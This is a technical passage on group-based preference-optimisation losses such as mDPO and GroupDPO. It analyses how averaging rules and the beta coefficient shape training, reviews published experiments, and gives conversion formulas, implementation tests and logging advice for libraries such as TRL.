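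The choice of average can therefore have a much larger effect in a preference loss than with a fixed advantage, as in reinforcement learning. In the earlier chosen group with 50 and 500 tokens, suppose the average token log-ratio has fallen to −0.1 in the short response and risen to +0.1 in the long one, the rejected score is zero, and $\beta=27.5$. With per-response averages, the two cancel, so the margin is zero and the sigmoid factor is 0.5. With the pooled average, the long response outweighs the short one, so the scaled margin is 2.25 and the factor is 0.095. Switching to the pooled average cuts the short response's total weight from 6.9 to 0.24, a factor of 29, even though that response needs more correction. With a fixed advantage, the same switch would reduce its weight by a factor of only 5.5.

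A designer who accepts the objection to per-response averaging but wants to avoid early saturation could compute the sigmoid factor from per-response averages and still weight all tokens equally, as the token sum does. For the prompt with 500 and 5,000 tokens per side, each token would keep a weight of 0.022, compared with 0.003 under the plain token sum. The implementation by Leng and colleagues would make this easy to try, because it computes a coefficient for each response before the gradient step and then treats it as a constant. But the resulting update is generally not the gradient of any loss, so it would need its own experiments before anyone relied on it.

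## What experiments on group size show

Most experiments on group losses compare training on several responses per side with training on one. Wang and colleagues made this comparison on tasks where variety matters and on data with unreliable labels. Leng and colleagues made it on general benchmarks, with four group losses. Neither team directly compared summed and averaged group scores on the same model, but some of their results allow an indirect comparison.

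### Random numbers, portraits and stories

For the random-number experiment, Wang and colleagues wrote prompts that ask for an integer from a range containing 6 to 11 numbers. They built about 3,000 pairs of groups, with numbers distributed evenly in the chosen group and unevenly in the rejected group. They tested each model on 100 new prompts, whose ranges could be much wider. For each prompt, they counted the model with the higher entropy (a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability) as the winner.

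With five responses per side, mDPO beat DPO on 80 per cent of the prompts, and mIPO beat IPO on 95 per cent. But DPO and IPO, which train on single pairs, beat the supervised baseline on 99 and 98 per cent, so single pairs can also teach a model to spread its answers. This is what one would expect if training responds to how often each number appears on the chosen and the rejected side. The win rates do not measure how much more even the distributions became. All models trained for 500 steps, so the group versions probably also trained on five times as many numbers.

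The image experiment used portraits of people in 50 occupations, 40 for training and 10 for testing. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the chosen images, then trained it further with either DPO or mDPO (six images per side). They measured variety with the Simpson index, the probability that two randomly drawn images belong to different categories.

| Model | Gender | Race |
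|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.110 | 0.124 |
| Fine-tuned on chosen images | 0.318 | 0.454 |
| Then DPO | 0.283 | 0.447 |
| Then mDPO, $k=6$ | 0.353 | 0.516 |
| Perfectly even | 0.5 | 0.667 |

Fine-tuning on the chosen images produced most of the improvement. mDPO added a little to both scores, while DPO lowered them. The gender index corresponds to a split of about 94 to 6 for the original model, 80 to 20 for the fine-tuned model, and 77 to 23 for the mDPO model. Each method was trained only once and tested on only ten occupations, so the difference between the last two splits could be due to chance.

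For fiction, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B for 600 steps with one, three or five stories per side. GPT-4o assigned each test story to one of five genres and answered 14 yes-or-no questions about its quality. In the table, genre distance is the KL divergence from an even spread over the five genres, so lower values are better. The last column gives the share of two-word sequences that are distinct.

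| Loss | Responses per side | Quality, out of 14 | Genre distance | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 10.57 | 0.170 | 0.187 |
| mDPO | 3 | 10.67 | 0.126 | 0.189 |
| mDPO | 5 | 11.48 | 0.142 | 0.192 |
| IPO | 1 | 10.62 | 0.125 | 0.189 |
| mIPO | 3 | 11.19 | 0.094 | 0.185 |
| mIPO | 5 | 10.81 | 0.050 | 0.209 |

If a model overuses one genre and divides the rest equally among the other four, a distance of 0.170 means that about 46 per cent of its stories belong to the overused genre, and a distance of 0.050 means about 34 per cent. An even spread would give each genre 20 per cent.

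Every group version had better quality and a more even spread of genres than its single-pair counterpart, but five responses were not always better than three. Going from three to five improved mDPO's quality but made its genres less even, whereas it reduced mIPO's quality and made its genres more even. On genre distance, single-pair IPO matched mDPO with three responses. The comparison between DPO and IPO does not isolate the effect of the loss function, because only the IPO and mIPO runs included an NLL term.

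Wang and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 0.1 for DPO and mDPO. Because a response's source determines its label in this setup, the optimal log-ratios are proportional to $k/\beta$ even with averaging, where $k$ is the group size. A fixed $\beta$ therefore gives each group size a different target, and $k=5$ might have performed better or worse with a $\beta$ chosen for that size.

### Groups and noisy labels

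To test groups on noisy labels, Wang and colleagues collected five responses to each prompt in Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, from each of two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3-70B and Llama 3-8B. They labelled every response from the larger model as chosen. After the usual supervised fine-tuning, they trained the base version of Llama 3-8B with one to five responses per side.

With GPT-4o as judge, mDPO and mIPO beat DPO and IPO trained on the same data. Results generally improved with $k$, except for mIPO at $k=5$. A further experiment with $k=5$ built new preference data from the previous round's models, and the win rate against the baseline rose with each round. Compared with training on Alpaca's original data, which was generated with GPT-4, training on the Llama responses produced a worse model at small $k$ and a better one at larger $k$.

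To test whether noisy labels explain the advantage of larger groups, the team asked GPT-4o to label groups of $k=1$, $2$ or $3$ responses on a fifth of the prompts. With these labels, larger groups had essentially no advantage, although $k=2$ did slightly better than $k=1$. With the original labels, both $k=2$ and $k=3$ beat $k=1$. Models trained on the original labels did worse than those trained on GPT-4o's, but the gap narrowed as $k$ grew.

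Wang and colleagues conclude that groups help much more when labels are noisy. The pattern fits this conclusion, but GPT-4o's labels only approximate correct ones. GPT-4o was also the judge in the main Alpaca comparison. If it judged this test too, models trained on its labels had an advantage because they had learned the judge's preferences.

The theoretical argument uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded random quantities is likely to fall from its expected value. Let $\delta$ be the difference in mean quality between chosen and rejected responses, and suppose the difference for a single pair always lies between $a$ and $b$. The total quality of $k$ chosen responses then exceeds that of $k$ rejected ones with a probability of at least

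$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{2k\delta^2}{(b-a)^2}\right).$$

The bound rises with $k$ and approaches 1, but it is very loose. If quality ranges from 0 to 10 and the chosen responses are better by 1 on average, the bound is 2.5 per cent for groups of five. It passes 50 per cent, the accuracy of a coin toss, only at $k=139$.

The probability of a correct label can also fall as the group grows, even while its lower bound rises. Suppose every rejected response has a quality of 8, while a chosen response has a quality of 9 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. The chosen side is better on average, with a mean of 8.1, and a single pair is labelled correctly 90 per cent of the time. In a group of five, one failure makes the chosen total lower, so the label is correct only 59 per cent of the time. When quality is normally distributed with equal spread, as in the example at the start, reliability improves with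 every increase in $k$, but the responses of a stronger model that occasionally fails completely may not be distributed that way.

Part of the improvement may also come from using more responses rather than from more reliable group labels, because the single-pair baseline in the main experiments used only one pair. At the first training step, every sigmoid factor is one half, so the mDPO gradient for five against five responses equals the average DPO gradient of five separate pairs. Training on all five pairs would therefore begin with the same update, even though the pair labels are less reliable.

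Later in training, sharing one sigmoid factor can protect against mislabelled pairs. Suppose four of the five pairs have a scaled margin of +2, and the fifth is mislabelled and has a margin of −2. DPO on the separate pairs gives the fifth pair a sigmoid factor of 0.88 and each of the others 0.12, so the mislabelled pair receives about two thirds of the total weight. Under mDPO, all five pairs have the same factor, 0.23, so the mislabelled pair receives one fifth. A comparison with DPO on all five pairs would show how much this protection matters.

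### Four group losses on general benchmarks

Leng and colleagues' offline experiments should have less noisy labels, since a reward model scored every response and every chosen response outscored every rejected one. The team trained Gemma 3 4B and Olmo 3 7B with eight responses per side, and Olmo 3.1 32B with four. All runs used length-normalised scores and, unless stated otherwise, an NLL term with a coefficient of 1.

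The next table gives the average score over 15 benchmarks for mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction following. The Gemma average leaves out two mathematics competitions that were too hard for the model. "Mean margin" is the mDPO loss with length-normalised scores. The single-pair baseline normally picks one chosen and one rejected response at random. Its "best against worst" version picks the responses with the highest and lowest reward-model scores.

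| Training | Gemma 3 4B | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.9 | 39.0 | 47.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen group | 29.8 | 42.7 | 52.2 |
| DPO, random pair | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| DPO, best against worst | 31.7 | 50.5 | 58.4 |
| Mean margin | 32.0 | 51.2 | 57.5 |
| MPO | 32.3 | 51.7 | 58.8 |
| All-Pairs | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 |
| Softmax | 32.8 | 50.9 | 58.4 |

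Leng and colleagues write that group losses consistently outperform single-pair training. This holds for random pairs on the two Olmo models, where the gains range from 1.0 to 3.5 points, but not on Gemma, where softmax equals DPO on random pairs and the other three group losses score lower.

Picking the best and worst responses gives DPO most of the same benefit on the Olmo models. It adds 2.0 points on the 7B model and 1.9 on the 32B model without training on more responses. All four group losses still score higher on the 7B model, by 0.4 to 1.5 points. On the 32B model, MPO and All-Pairs score higher, Softmax ties, and the mean-margin loss scores 0.9 points lower. Leng and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is smaller against this baseline but say their conclusion is unchanged. Their results support the weaker claim that some group losses improve on a well-chosen pair on some models.

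Most of the gain from group losses on the 32B model is in mathematics. Random pairs average 52.8 on the six mathematics benchmarks, while the group losses average between 57.7 and 59.8. On the other nine benchmarks, random pairs average 59.0. Only All-Pairs does better, at 59.5, and the mean-margin loss is lowest, at 57.3.

The choice of checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) may contribute to this pattern. The team tested its models on mathematics every 100 steps, ran the final evaluation on both the checkpoint with the best mathematics score and the last checkpoint, and reported whichever did better. The effect is large for some Gemma runs. The mean-margin score of 32.0 comes from step 100 of 1,139, and by the last step the average had fallen to 29.7. Softmax reached 32.8 at step 200 and fell to 28.2 by the end. When only final checkpoints are compared, using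 the best $\beta$ for each loss, random-pair DPO leads every group loss on Gemma by 0.9 to 1.7 points.

### The coefficient, the group size and the amount of computation

For Gemma and the 7B model, Leng and colleagues tried four values of $\beta$ for each group loss and for random-pair DPO, and reported the one with the highest average on the benchmarks themselves. They give results for best-against-worst pairs only at $\beta=2$. The next table shows the 7B results, again using the better of the two checkpoints.

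| $\beta$ | DPO, random pair | Mean margin | MPO | All-Pairs | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.5 | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.0 | 50.9 |
| 5 | 46.5 | 50.4 | 51.7 | 50.7 | 48.2 |
| 10 | 44.3 | 50.8 | 46.5 | 47.6 | 45.3 |
| 15 | 43.3 | 51.2 | 44.9 | 45.6 | 43.8 |

For every loss except mean margin, the difference between scores at the best and worst $\beta$ is larger than any difference between the losses' best scores. At $\beta=2$, the mean-margin loss scores 49.8, below the 50.5 of best-against-worst pairs. Its lead over that baseline in the main results therefore depends on $\beta$, which the team tuned for only one of the two losses.

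The mean-margin loss is also the only one that improves steadily as $\beta$ grows. This may be because a sigmoid loss penalises variation in the scores, and the penalty increases with $\beta$. All-Pairs applies a sigmoid to each pair, whereas the mean-margin loss averages over eight responses first, which reduces the penalty and allows a larger $\beta$. The experiments did not test this explanation.

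Tuning also affects the results for different group sizes. Leng and colleagues trained the 7B model with two, four and eight responses per side, keeping $\beta$ fixed for each loss. With one response per side, all four losses reduce to DPO, so the single-pair results at the same $\beta$ provide the one-response entry in each row.

| Loss | $\beta$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=4$ | $k=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
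| Mean margin | 15 | 43.3 | 45.4 | 49.8 | 51.2 |
| MPO | 5 | 46.5 | 49.4 | 50.9 | 51.7 |
| All-Pairs | 2 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 51.7 | 52.0 |
| Softmax | 2 | 48.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 50.9 |

Leng and colleagues report steady improvement up to a group size of 8 and little change after that. They count both sides together, so a group size of 8 corresponds to $k=4$ here. The table broadly agrees, although results with the mean-margin loss still improve by 1.4 points between $k=4$ and $k=8$.

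The table uses the coefficients that worked best at $k=8$, which puts smaller groups at a disadvantage. For the mean-margin loss, the score rises by 7.9 points from $k=1$ to $k=8$ at $\beta=15$. With the best $\beta$ for each of these two sizes, the gain is 2.7 points, from 48.5 to 51.2. The other 5.2 points come from using a coefficient that does not suit single pairs. The team did not tune $\beta$ for the sizes in between, so the best scores at those sizes are unknown.

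Larger groups also require more computation. Every offline run took 1,139 steps with a batch size of 128, apparently counted in prompts, so a step processes 256 responses with single pairs and 2,048 with eight responses per side. With eight per side, the NLL term also covers eight chosen responses per prompt instead of one. Training on those chosen responses alone reaches only 42.7 on the 7B model, so they cannot explain the whole gain. But no DPO run in the experiments applies the NLL term to all eight chosen responses, and none uses single pairs with the same total number of responses as the larger groups.

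On Gemma, two of the reported results allow a rough comparison at similar numbers of training responses. The mean-margin model had processed about 205,000 responses by step 100 and scored 32.0. Random-pair DPO processed about 292,000 in its full run and scored 32.8.

Gupta and colleagues report that MPO improves the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by up to about 17.5 per cent over the strongest earlier method. The comparison is between complete training methods, so it does not isolate the effect of the number of responses. They also found that MPO produced larger margins between chosen and rejected responses during training than competing methods. Leng and colleagues likewise observed larger margins for all four group losses than for random pairs at equal $\beta$. A larger margin means the model has moved further in the direction of the labels, which can happen because the loss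 is better or because training is faster. All these runs used the same learning rate, and a higher one might have brought single pairs closer to the group losses.

### Collapse without the NLL term

The advantage of groups in these experiments also depends on the NLL term. Leng and colleagues trained Gemma and the 7B model at $\beta=2$ with and without the term. The table shows the averages at the final step.

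| Loss | Gemma, with NLL | Gemma, without | Olmo 7B, with NLL | Olmo 7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pair | 31.3 | 24.1 | 48.3 | 45.6 |
| Mean margin | 29.7 | 8.6 | 47.8 | 2.1 |
| MPO | 30.3 | 15.6 | 51.2 | 4.5 |
| All-Pairs | 30.2 | 17.5 | 52.0 | 11.3 |
| Softmax | 28.9 | 16.4 | 50.0 | 8.8 |

Without the NLL term, the 7B model's score collapsed under the group losses but fell by less than 3 points under DPO on random pairs. Earlier checkpoints avoid the collapse but do not restore the group losses' advantage over DPO. The best reported 7B checkpoints for the group losses without the term, from steps 200 and 300, scored between 42.2 and 46.1, compared with 45.8 for DPO.

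In the 7B runs without the NLL term, the implicit reward of chosen responses fell sharply for all four group losses. With the term, it mostly stayed up. The length-normalised comparison alone does not stop the chosen and rejected groups from falling together. Wang and colleagues describe the NLL term as a penalty that enforces a constraint on minimising the preference loss, which is that the average log-likelihood of chosen responses must stay above a fixed level.

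The mean-margin loss collapsed furthest on both models, perhaps because it is the only one of the four losses that does not reduce the weight of a rejected response that is already very unlikely.

The low coefficient probably contributed too. At $\beta=2$, the sigmoid factor falls to 0.12 only when the average token log-ratios of the two groups differ by 1, meaning their token probabilities have moved apart by a factor of 2.7. At $\beta=15$, a factor of 1.14 is enough. In the fiction experiment, mDPO trained for 600 steps with no NLL term and still improved story quality. That experiment summed the score over tokens with $\beta=0.1$, which for a 300-token story is equivalent to averaging with $\beta=30$. The offline ablation covers only $\beta=2$, so it does not show whether a larger coefficient could replace the NLL term.

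### Groups of correct and incorrect answers

In the online experiment, where the sizes of the correct and incorrect groups vary between problems, Leng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model at $\beta=5$. The table gives the average over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Loss | Without NLL | With NLL |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pair | 43.5 | 45.7 |
| Mean margin | 46.6 | 47.6 |
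| MPO | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| All-Pairs | 45.9 | 46.6 |
| Softmax | 44.1 | 47.3 |

With the NLL term, group losses beat random pairs by 0.9 to 1.9 points. They also led here without it, by 0.6 to 3.1 points, although several of those runs later collapsed. The team tested the models every five steps during 100 steps of training and reported the best checkpoint, so any later decline did not affect a run's score. Picking the highest of about 20 test results also raises every score somewhat and favours runs whose results fluctuate more.

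### Adding compared with averaging

Because the offline groups are all the same size, the results at different values of $\beta$ provide an indirect comparison of sums and averages. Adding the eight length-normalised scores at $\beta=2$ is the same as averaging them at $\beta=16$, which is close to the largest value that Leng and colleagues tried.

On the 7B model, the averaged loss scored 49.8 at $\beta=2$ and 51.2 at $\beta=15$. On Gemma, raising $\beta$ from 2 to 15 changed the score from 32.0 to 31.7 at the selected checkpoints and from 29.7 to 31.3 at the final step. Omitting the division by eight at $\beta=2$ would probably have produced a slightly better 7B model. A comparison of the loss with and without this division at a single fixed $\beta$ could therefore favour either one.

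Separating the effects of the two choices from that of $\beta$ requires groups of unequal size. Wang and colleagues always compare equal groups. The online experiment has unequal groups, but all its mean-margin runs average within each group. Its other losses give limited evidence about a milder effect of group size, the logarithmic offset in MPO and Softmax. With the NLL term, MPO scored 47.6 and Softmax 47.3, while the losses without the offset, All-Pairs and mean-margin, scored 46.6 and 47.6. The offset therefore had no visible effect on accuracy.

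## Setting beta and checking an implementation

A wrong divisor or a badly matched $\beta$ can change results more than the choice between two group losses, so both need settling before any comparison. The work goes in this order:

1. Record the group sizes and response lengths on the chosen and the rejected side.
2. Decide whether prompts, responses or tokens should count equally.
3. Choose the averaging rule that produces this weighting.
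4. Convert $\beta$ to the scale of that rule.
5. Test the implementation.
6. Compare methods, with a separate search over $\beta$ for each.

### Measuring the data and choosing a rule

Step 1 needs the 10th and 90th percentiles as well as the averages, to show how much sizes and lengths vary. It also needs the difference in size between the two sides of each prompt, to show how often unequal groups will matter. The lengths should be those that enter the loss. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for DPO in its TRL library, gives a default limit of 1,024 tokens per sequence, and the code keeps only the start of anything longer. If the prompt takes up 300 tokens, a 3,000-token response enters the loss as 724 tokens without its end marker. In online training the sizes also change as the model improves, so the code should keep recording them.

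If prompts should count equally, the loss should average over both responses and tokens. Within each group, the per-response average gives responses equal weight, while the pooled average gives tokens equal weight. If tokens should count equally across the whole dataset, the token sum works as long as all groups are the same size.

If some prompts should count more than others, perhaps because their groups are larger, the weight should multiply $-\log\sigma$ so that it does not cause earlier saturation.

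### Converting beta

Suppose every group has $k$ responses of $L$ tokens each, and the average token log-ratios of the two sides differ by $d$. The margin is $kLd$ if the loss adds everything up, $Ld$ if it averages over responses, and $d$ if it averages over tokens as well. The loss depends only on $\beta$ times the margin, so all three versions are the same function when

$$kL\,\beta_{\text{sum}}=L\,\beta_{\text{response}}=\beta_{\text{token}}.$$

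Thus $\beta_{\text{response}}=k\,\beta_{\text{sum}}$ and $\beta_{\text{token}}=kL\,\beta_{\text{sum}}$. With eight 500-token responses per side ($k=8$, $L=500$), a coefficient of 0.01 on the full sum becomes 0.08 after averaging over responses and 40 after averaging over both responses and tokens.

For a single pair ($k=1$), dividing the token-average coefficient by the response length gives the equivalent $\beta$ in ordinary DPO. At 500 tokens, a coefficient of 2 corresponds to a $\beta$ of 0.004, and a coefficient of 15 corresponds to 0.03.

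The table converts several published settings in this way. TRL's default for $\beta$ is 0.1. In their Hugging Face training slides, *Aligning LLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, Tunstall and Beeching advise testing values from 0.01 to 1. The last two columns assume 500-token responses.

| Setting | Published $\beta$ | Tokens | In summed DPO | On token averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL default (Hugging Face) | 0.1 | Summed | 0.1 | 50 |
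| Suggested range (Tunstall and Beeching) | 0.01 to 1 | Summed | 0.01 to 1 | 5 to 500 |
| mDPO, fiction (Wang and colleagues) | 0.1 | Summed | 0.1 | 50 |
| GroupDPO, offline (Leng and colleagues) | 2 to 15 | Averaged | 0.004 to 0.03 | 2 to 15 |
| GroupDPO, online (Leng and colleagues) | 5 | Averaged | 0.01 | 5 |
| *Limite 1B* | 5 | Averaged | 0.01 | 5 |

The printed beta for mDPO is 20 to 150 times smaller than the offline GroupDPO values, but at this length its effective coefficient is 3 to 25 times larger. The effective coefficient depends as much on response length as on the printed beta. *Limite 1B* trains on long reasoning traces, and for a 10,000-token response its beta of 5 is equivalent to a beta of only 0.0005 in summed DPO.

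This conversion is easy to forget in TRL, where the summed and averaged DPO losses have the same default $\beta$ of 0.1. In March 2026, *Add length-normalized sigmoid loss type to DPO trainer* (BrownianNotion, 2026) proposed adding the averaged loss, which was used to train the Tulu 3 and OLMo models. The manual now lists it as `sigmoid_norm`, next to the summed `sigmoid` loss. A user who switches from `sigmoid` to `sigmoid_norm` without changing $\beta$ gets the equivalent of $\beta = 0.0002$ in summed DPO for 500-token responses. When the average token log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses differ by 0.4, the scaled margin is only 0.04, and the loss has fallen only from 0.693 to 0.673.

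### When lengths vary

The conversion is exact only if every response has the same length. If four pairs have 100 tokens per side and one has 2,100, the mean length is 500, and converting a summed $\beta$ of 0.01 at that length gives 5. An averaged loss with $\beta=5$ then acts like summed DPO with $\beta=0.05$ on the short pairs, five times the original value, and with $\beta=0.0024$ on the long pair, about a quarter of it.

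A separate $\beta$ for each pair does not help if the chosen and rejected responses differ in length, as with groups of unequal size. With 200 chosen and 800 rejected tokens, the averaged loss multiplies the chosen log-ratio by 0.025 and the rejected one by 0.00625, so no single $\beta$ can match both.

The converted value can still be a starting point for a search. Multiplying the old coefficient by the 10th and 90th percentiles of response length gives a reasonable range. If those percentiles are 100 and 2,000 tokens, a summed $\beta$ of 0.01 gives a range of 1 to 20.

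One can also estimate a starting beta from measured margins. After a short pilot run, one can compute each prompt's unscaled margin under both rules on the same saved model. If the typical size is 12 for the sum and 0.03 for the average, beta should grow by a factor of 400, from 0.01 to 4, to keep the typical argument of the sigmoid the same. This cannot preserve the weights of individual prompts, because the new rule changes them.

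### What AdamW hides

AdamW, TRL's default optimiser, keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient, $\hat g$, and of its square, $\hat v$. Apart from weight decay, it moves the parameter by

$$-\eta\,\frac{\hat g}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the whole loss by a constant $c$ throughout training multiplies both $\hat g$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ by $c$, so the step stays almost the same. Weight decay is a separate pull towards zero that does not depend on the gradient. Someone who accidentally divides the whole loss by 100 may therefore see nearly identical training curves.

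The cancellation fails when gradients are small enough for $\epsilon$, which TRL sets to $10^{-8}$, to matter. If a gradient of norm 1 is spread evenly over 7 billion parameters, each component has a magnitude of about $1.2\times10^{-5}$, far larger than $\epsilon$. At a norm of 0.001, the magnitude is about $1.2\times10^{-8}$, and $\epsilon$ cuts the step by almost half.

Gradient clipping can hide a constant factor too. By default, TRL scales down any gradient with a norm above 1. If this happens at every step, a larger loss makes no difference. If it happens only at some steps, a larger loss changes which batches the code scales down, and so how much each batch counts.

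A factor inside the sigmoid does not cancel in this way. At the first step all margins are zero, so doubling $\beta$ in a loss without an NLL term only doubles the gradient, and AdamW takes almost the same step. Later steps differ because the larger $\beta$ makes prompts saturate sooner. With AdamW, the learning rate therefore controls the initial speed of training, while $\beta$ mainly controls how far the margins move before the gradient shrinks.

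AdamW also leaves the relative weight of prompts within a batch unchanged, and it does not equalise step sizes across batches. At TRL's default setting, its average of squared gradients covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, so a batch with an unusually large gradient still produces a larger step.

$\beta$ also still affects the balance between the preference term and an NLL term. In the GroupDPO loss for a single pair, the average log-likelihood of the chosen response has a first-step weight of $\beta/2$ from the preference term and 1 from the NLL term. These weights are equal at $\beta=2$, but at $\beta=15$ the preference term's weight is 7.5 times larger. Leng and colleagues' search over $\beta$ therefore also varied the relative strength of the NLL term. Raising the NLL coefficient in proportion to $\beta$ would separate the two effects.

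Converting $\beta$ preserves the balance between the preference and NLL terms only if the scale of the NLL term stays the same. With $\beta=0.01$ on token sums, the preference term gives each token of a 500-token chosen response a weight of 0.005. An NLL term averaged over tokens adds 0.002 per token, while a summed NLL term adds 1 per token and leaves the preference term with almost no influence.

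### The IPO loss in TRL

A well-known error of this kind occurred in TRL. Hugging Face's release notes *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss, DPOTrainer* announced IPO's addition to the library, but the code summed token log-likelihoods over each response when it should have averaged them. The notes for version 0.7.11, *DPO important fixes*, report that the team had fixed the IPO loss and that its newest experiments gave consistent results, but include no scores from before or after the change. The *TRL documentation* for a related trainer now describes IPO as a loss on length-normalised log-probabilities.

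The published formula does not prevent the error. Read literally, it uses the log-likelihood of the whole response, which is a sum over tokens. Azar and colleagues tested it on toy problems where each response was a single action, so the sum and the average were equal and the tests could not show which to use.

The choice had a large effect on the target. *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, the guide to Hugging Face's comparison of DPO, IPO and KTO (a loss that does not need paired responses), lists the beta values searched at a fixed learning rate: 0.01, and 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. For IPO, TRL uses beta as $\tau$. The table shows how far the average token log-ratios of two 500-token responses must move apart to reach the target.

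| $\tau$ | Target margin | Difference per token, summed | Difference per token, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.1 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.0011 | 0.56 |

At $\tau=0.1$, the summed loss stops widening the gap between the two sides once their token probabilities have moved apart by about 1 per cent. The averaged loss would stop only once they had moved apart by a factor of 148 per token, which useful training never approaches. Its gradient therefore stays almost constant, and over most of the search range $\tau$ acts like a constant factor on the whole loss. AdamW largely cancels such a factor, so the averaged loss should be much less sensitive to $\tau$ than the summed one. This prediction follows from the formulas, and the release notes provide no data to test it.

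Results from this period need careful interpretation. In March 2024, Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* (2024) advised readers to use the development version of TRL for IPO because of a "discrepancy". It also summarised Hugging Face's comparison on MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, in which IPO helped the Zephyr model but not OpenHermes. Argilla does not say which version of the loss produced those scores, so we cannot tell from them what the correction changed.

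### Tests with known answers

Checking only that training runs without errors would not catch the summed IPO loss, and neither would checking the first loss value. At the first step all log-ratios are zero, so a DPO-style loss equals 0.693 under every averaging rule and every $\beta$. A useful test feeds made-up, non-zero token log-ratios to the loss function and compares the loss and gradients with hand-calculated values.

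A group of two responses is enough to identify the averaging rule. If a 50-token response has a log-ratio of −0.1 per token and a 500-token response has one of +0.1, the group score should be 45 for the full sum, 22.5 for the token sum averaged over responses, 0 for the per-response average and 0.082 for the pooled average. Dividing the 22.5 by a fixed 1,000 should give 0.0225.

**Duplicating every response in a group** should leave the mean-margin and All-Pairs losses unchanged and give each copy half the original gradient weight. This should also hold when only the chosen or only the rejected responses are duplicated. If the code never divides by group size, the group's score doubles. With MPO and Softmax, the margin should shift by their logarithmic offset of 0.69 (in Softmax, only when the rejected group doubles). The variance-corrected mIPO loss also changes, because the correction treats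 the copies as independent samples. For two responses with log-ratios of 0 and 4, duplication cuts that group's correction from 4 to 1.33.

**Lowering all token log-ratios by 0.01** tests how the code normalises for group size and length. The two sides must differ in both, as in the earlier example of two 100-token chosen responses and six 300-token rejected ones. The margin should not change under either form of token averaging. In that example, it should rise by 2 if the code sums over tokens and averages over responses, and by 16 if it sums over both. An NLL term averaged over tokens should rise by 0.01 times its coefficient, so switching that term off during the test is easier.

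A response should have the same score and gradients alone as it does in a batch with a much longer one, where software adds padding tokens to make every row the same length. If the code divides the score of a 200-token response by a padded length of 1,000, the result is a fifth of the correct value. If it includes a 300-token prompt in the divisor, the result is 40 per cent of the correct value. BrownianNotion's code avoids both errors by counting only the response tokens marked in a mask, with a minimum of 1 to prevent division by zero when a response is empty. TRL version 0.7.11 included a fix for padding in the DPO trainer.

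**Splitting one group across devices** should give the same loss and gradients as running it on a single device. Suppose two devices each hold one chosen and one rejected response from the same group, and the scaled margin is 4 on the first device and −2 on the second. The full group has a mean margin of 1, so all four responses share a sigmoid factor of 0.27. If each device computes its own loss, the factors are 0.02 and 0.88, and the responses on the second device receive 49 times the weight of those on the first.

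A possible remedy is to compute a fixed coefficient for each response before the gradient step, as Leng and colleagues do. The coefficients depend only on the responses' scores, which come from a forward pass without gradients. When training runs on several devices, the code must collect the whole group's scores before computing the coefficients. It must also divide by the number of groups in the whole batch. Many training frameworks also average gradients over devices, so an implementation that overlooks this divides twice. That error would be hard to notice with AdamW unless the loss included an NLL term with a different scale.

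This method differentiates a quantity that has the same gradient as the group loss but a different value. At the first step this quantity is zero, while the DPO-style loss is 0.693, so the code should log the loss from the forward pass instead.

Leng and colleagues compared their method with a direct implementation on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using batches of random tokens and two, four or eight responses per group. The cosine similarity between the two gradients was at least 0.96, and mostly above 0.98. Cosine similarity ignores the size of a gradient, so it cannot reveal a wrong constant factor. The team also measured the differences between the gradients and between the parameter updates after ten steps, and found that neither grew steadily with group size.

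They ran the comparison in 16-bit precision, as in their main training, and rounding explains part of the difference. 32-bit precision is better for finding faults. Counting one token too many in a 200-token response changes the score by only 0.5 per cent, which rounding in a 16-bit run could easily hide.

### What to log

TRL logs the average implicit reward on each side, the margin between them, the share of correctly ordered pairs and the gradient norm before clipping. Averages over the batch can conceal a loss that depends on group size or length. A group implementation should also record these quantities:

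- the unscaled margin and sigmoid factor of each prompt, with its group sizes and lengths
- the average token log-ratio on each side
- separate gradient norms for the preference and NLL terms
- the length of new answers to a fixed set of prompts.

The logs can then reveal the following faults.

| Fault | What the logs show |
|---|---|
| $\beta$ far too small | The sigmoid factor stays near 0.5 and the loss near 0.69 while the token log-ratios move apart |
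| $\beta$ far too large | Factors approach 0 or 1 within a few steps, and a few wrongly ordered prompts supply most of the gradient |
| No division by group size | Among correctly ordered prompts with similar token log-ratios, those with more responses have lower factors |
| No division by length | Among correctly ordered prompts with similar token log-ratios, those with longer responses have lower factors |
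| Padding in the divisor | The score of a fixed response changes with the other responses in its batch |
| Separate losses for parts of a group | The loss on a fixed batch changes with the number of devices |
| NLL term too weak | Chosen and rejected log-ratios both fall sharply while the margin keeps growing |
| NLL term too strong | The NLL gradient is far larger than the preference gradient, and the margin hardly grows |

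A coefficient of $\beta=5$ is far too large for token sums. With two 500-token responses, a difference of only 0.002 per token gives a scaled margin of 5 and a factor of 0.007.

Some of TRL's metrics are easy to misread. The logged margin is scaled by $\beta$, so two models with identical log-ratios have margins that differ 7.5-fold if one run uses $\beta = 2$ and the other $\beta = 15$. Dividing by $\beta$ makes them comparable. The share of correctly ordered pairs depends only on the sign of the margin, so it cannot be used to detect a wrong coefficient. The manual defines the reward as $\beta$ times the full log-ratio, without dividing by length. With `sigmoid_norm`, a reward computed this way does not match the score inside the sigmoid.

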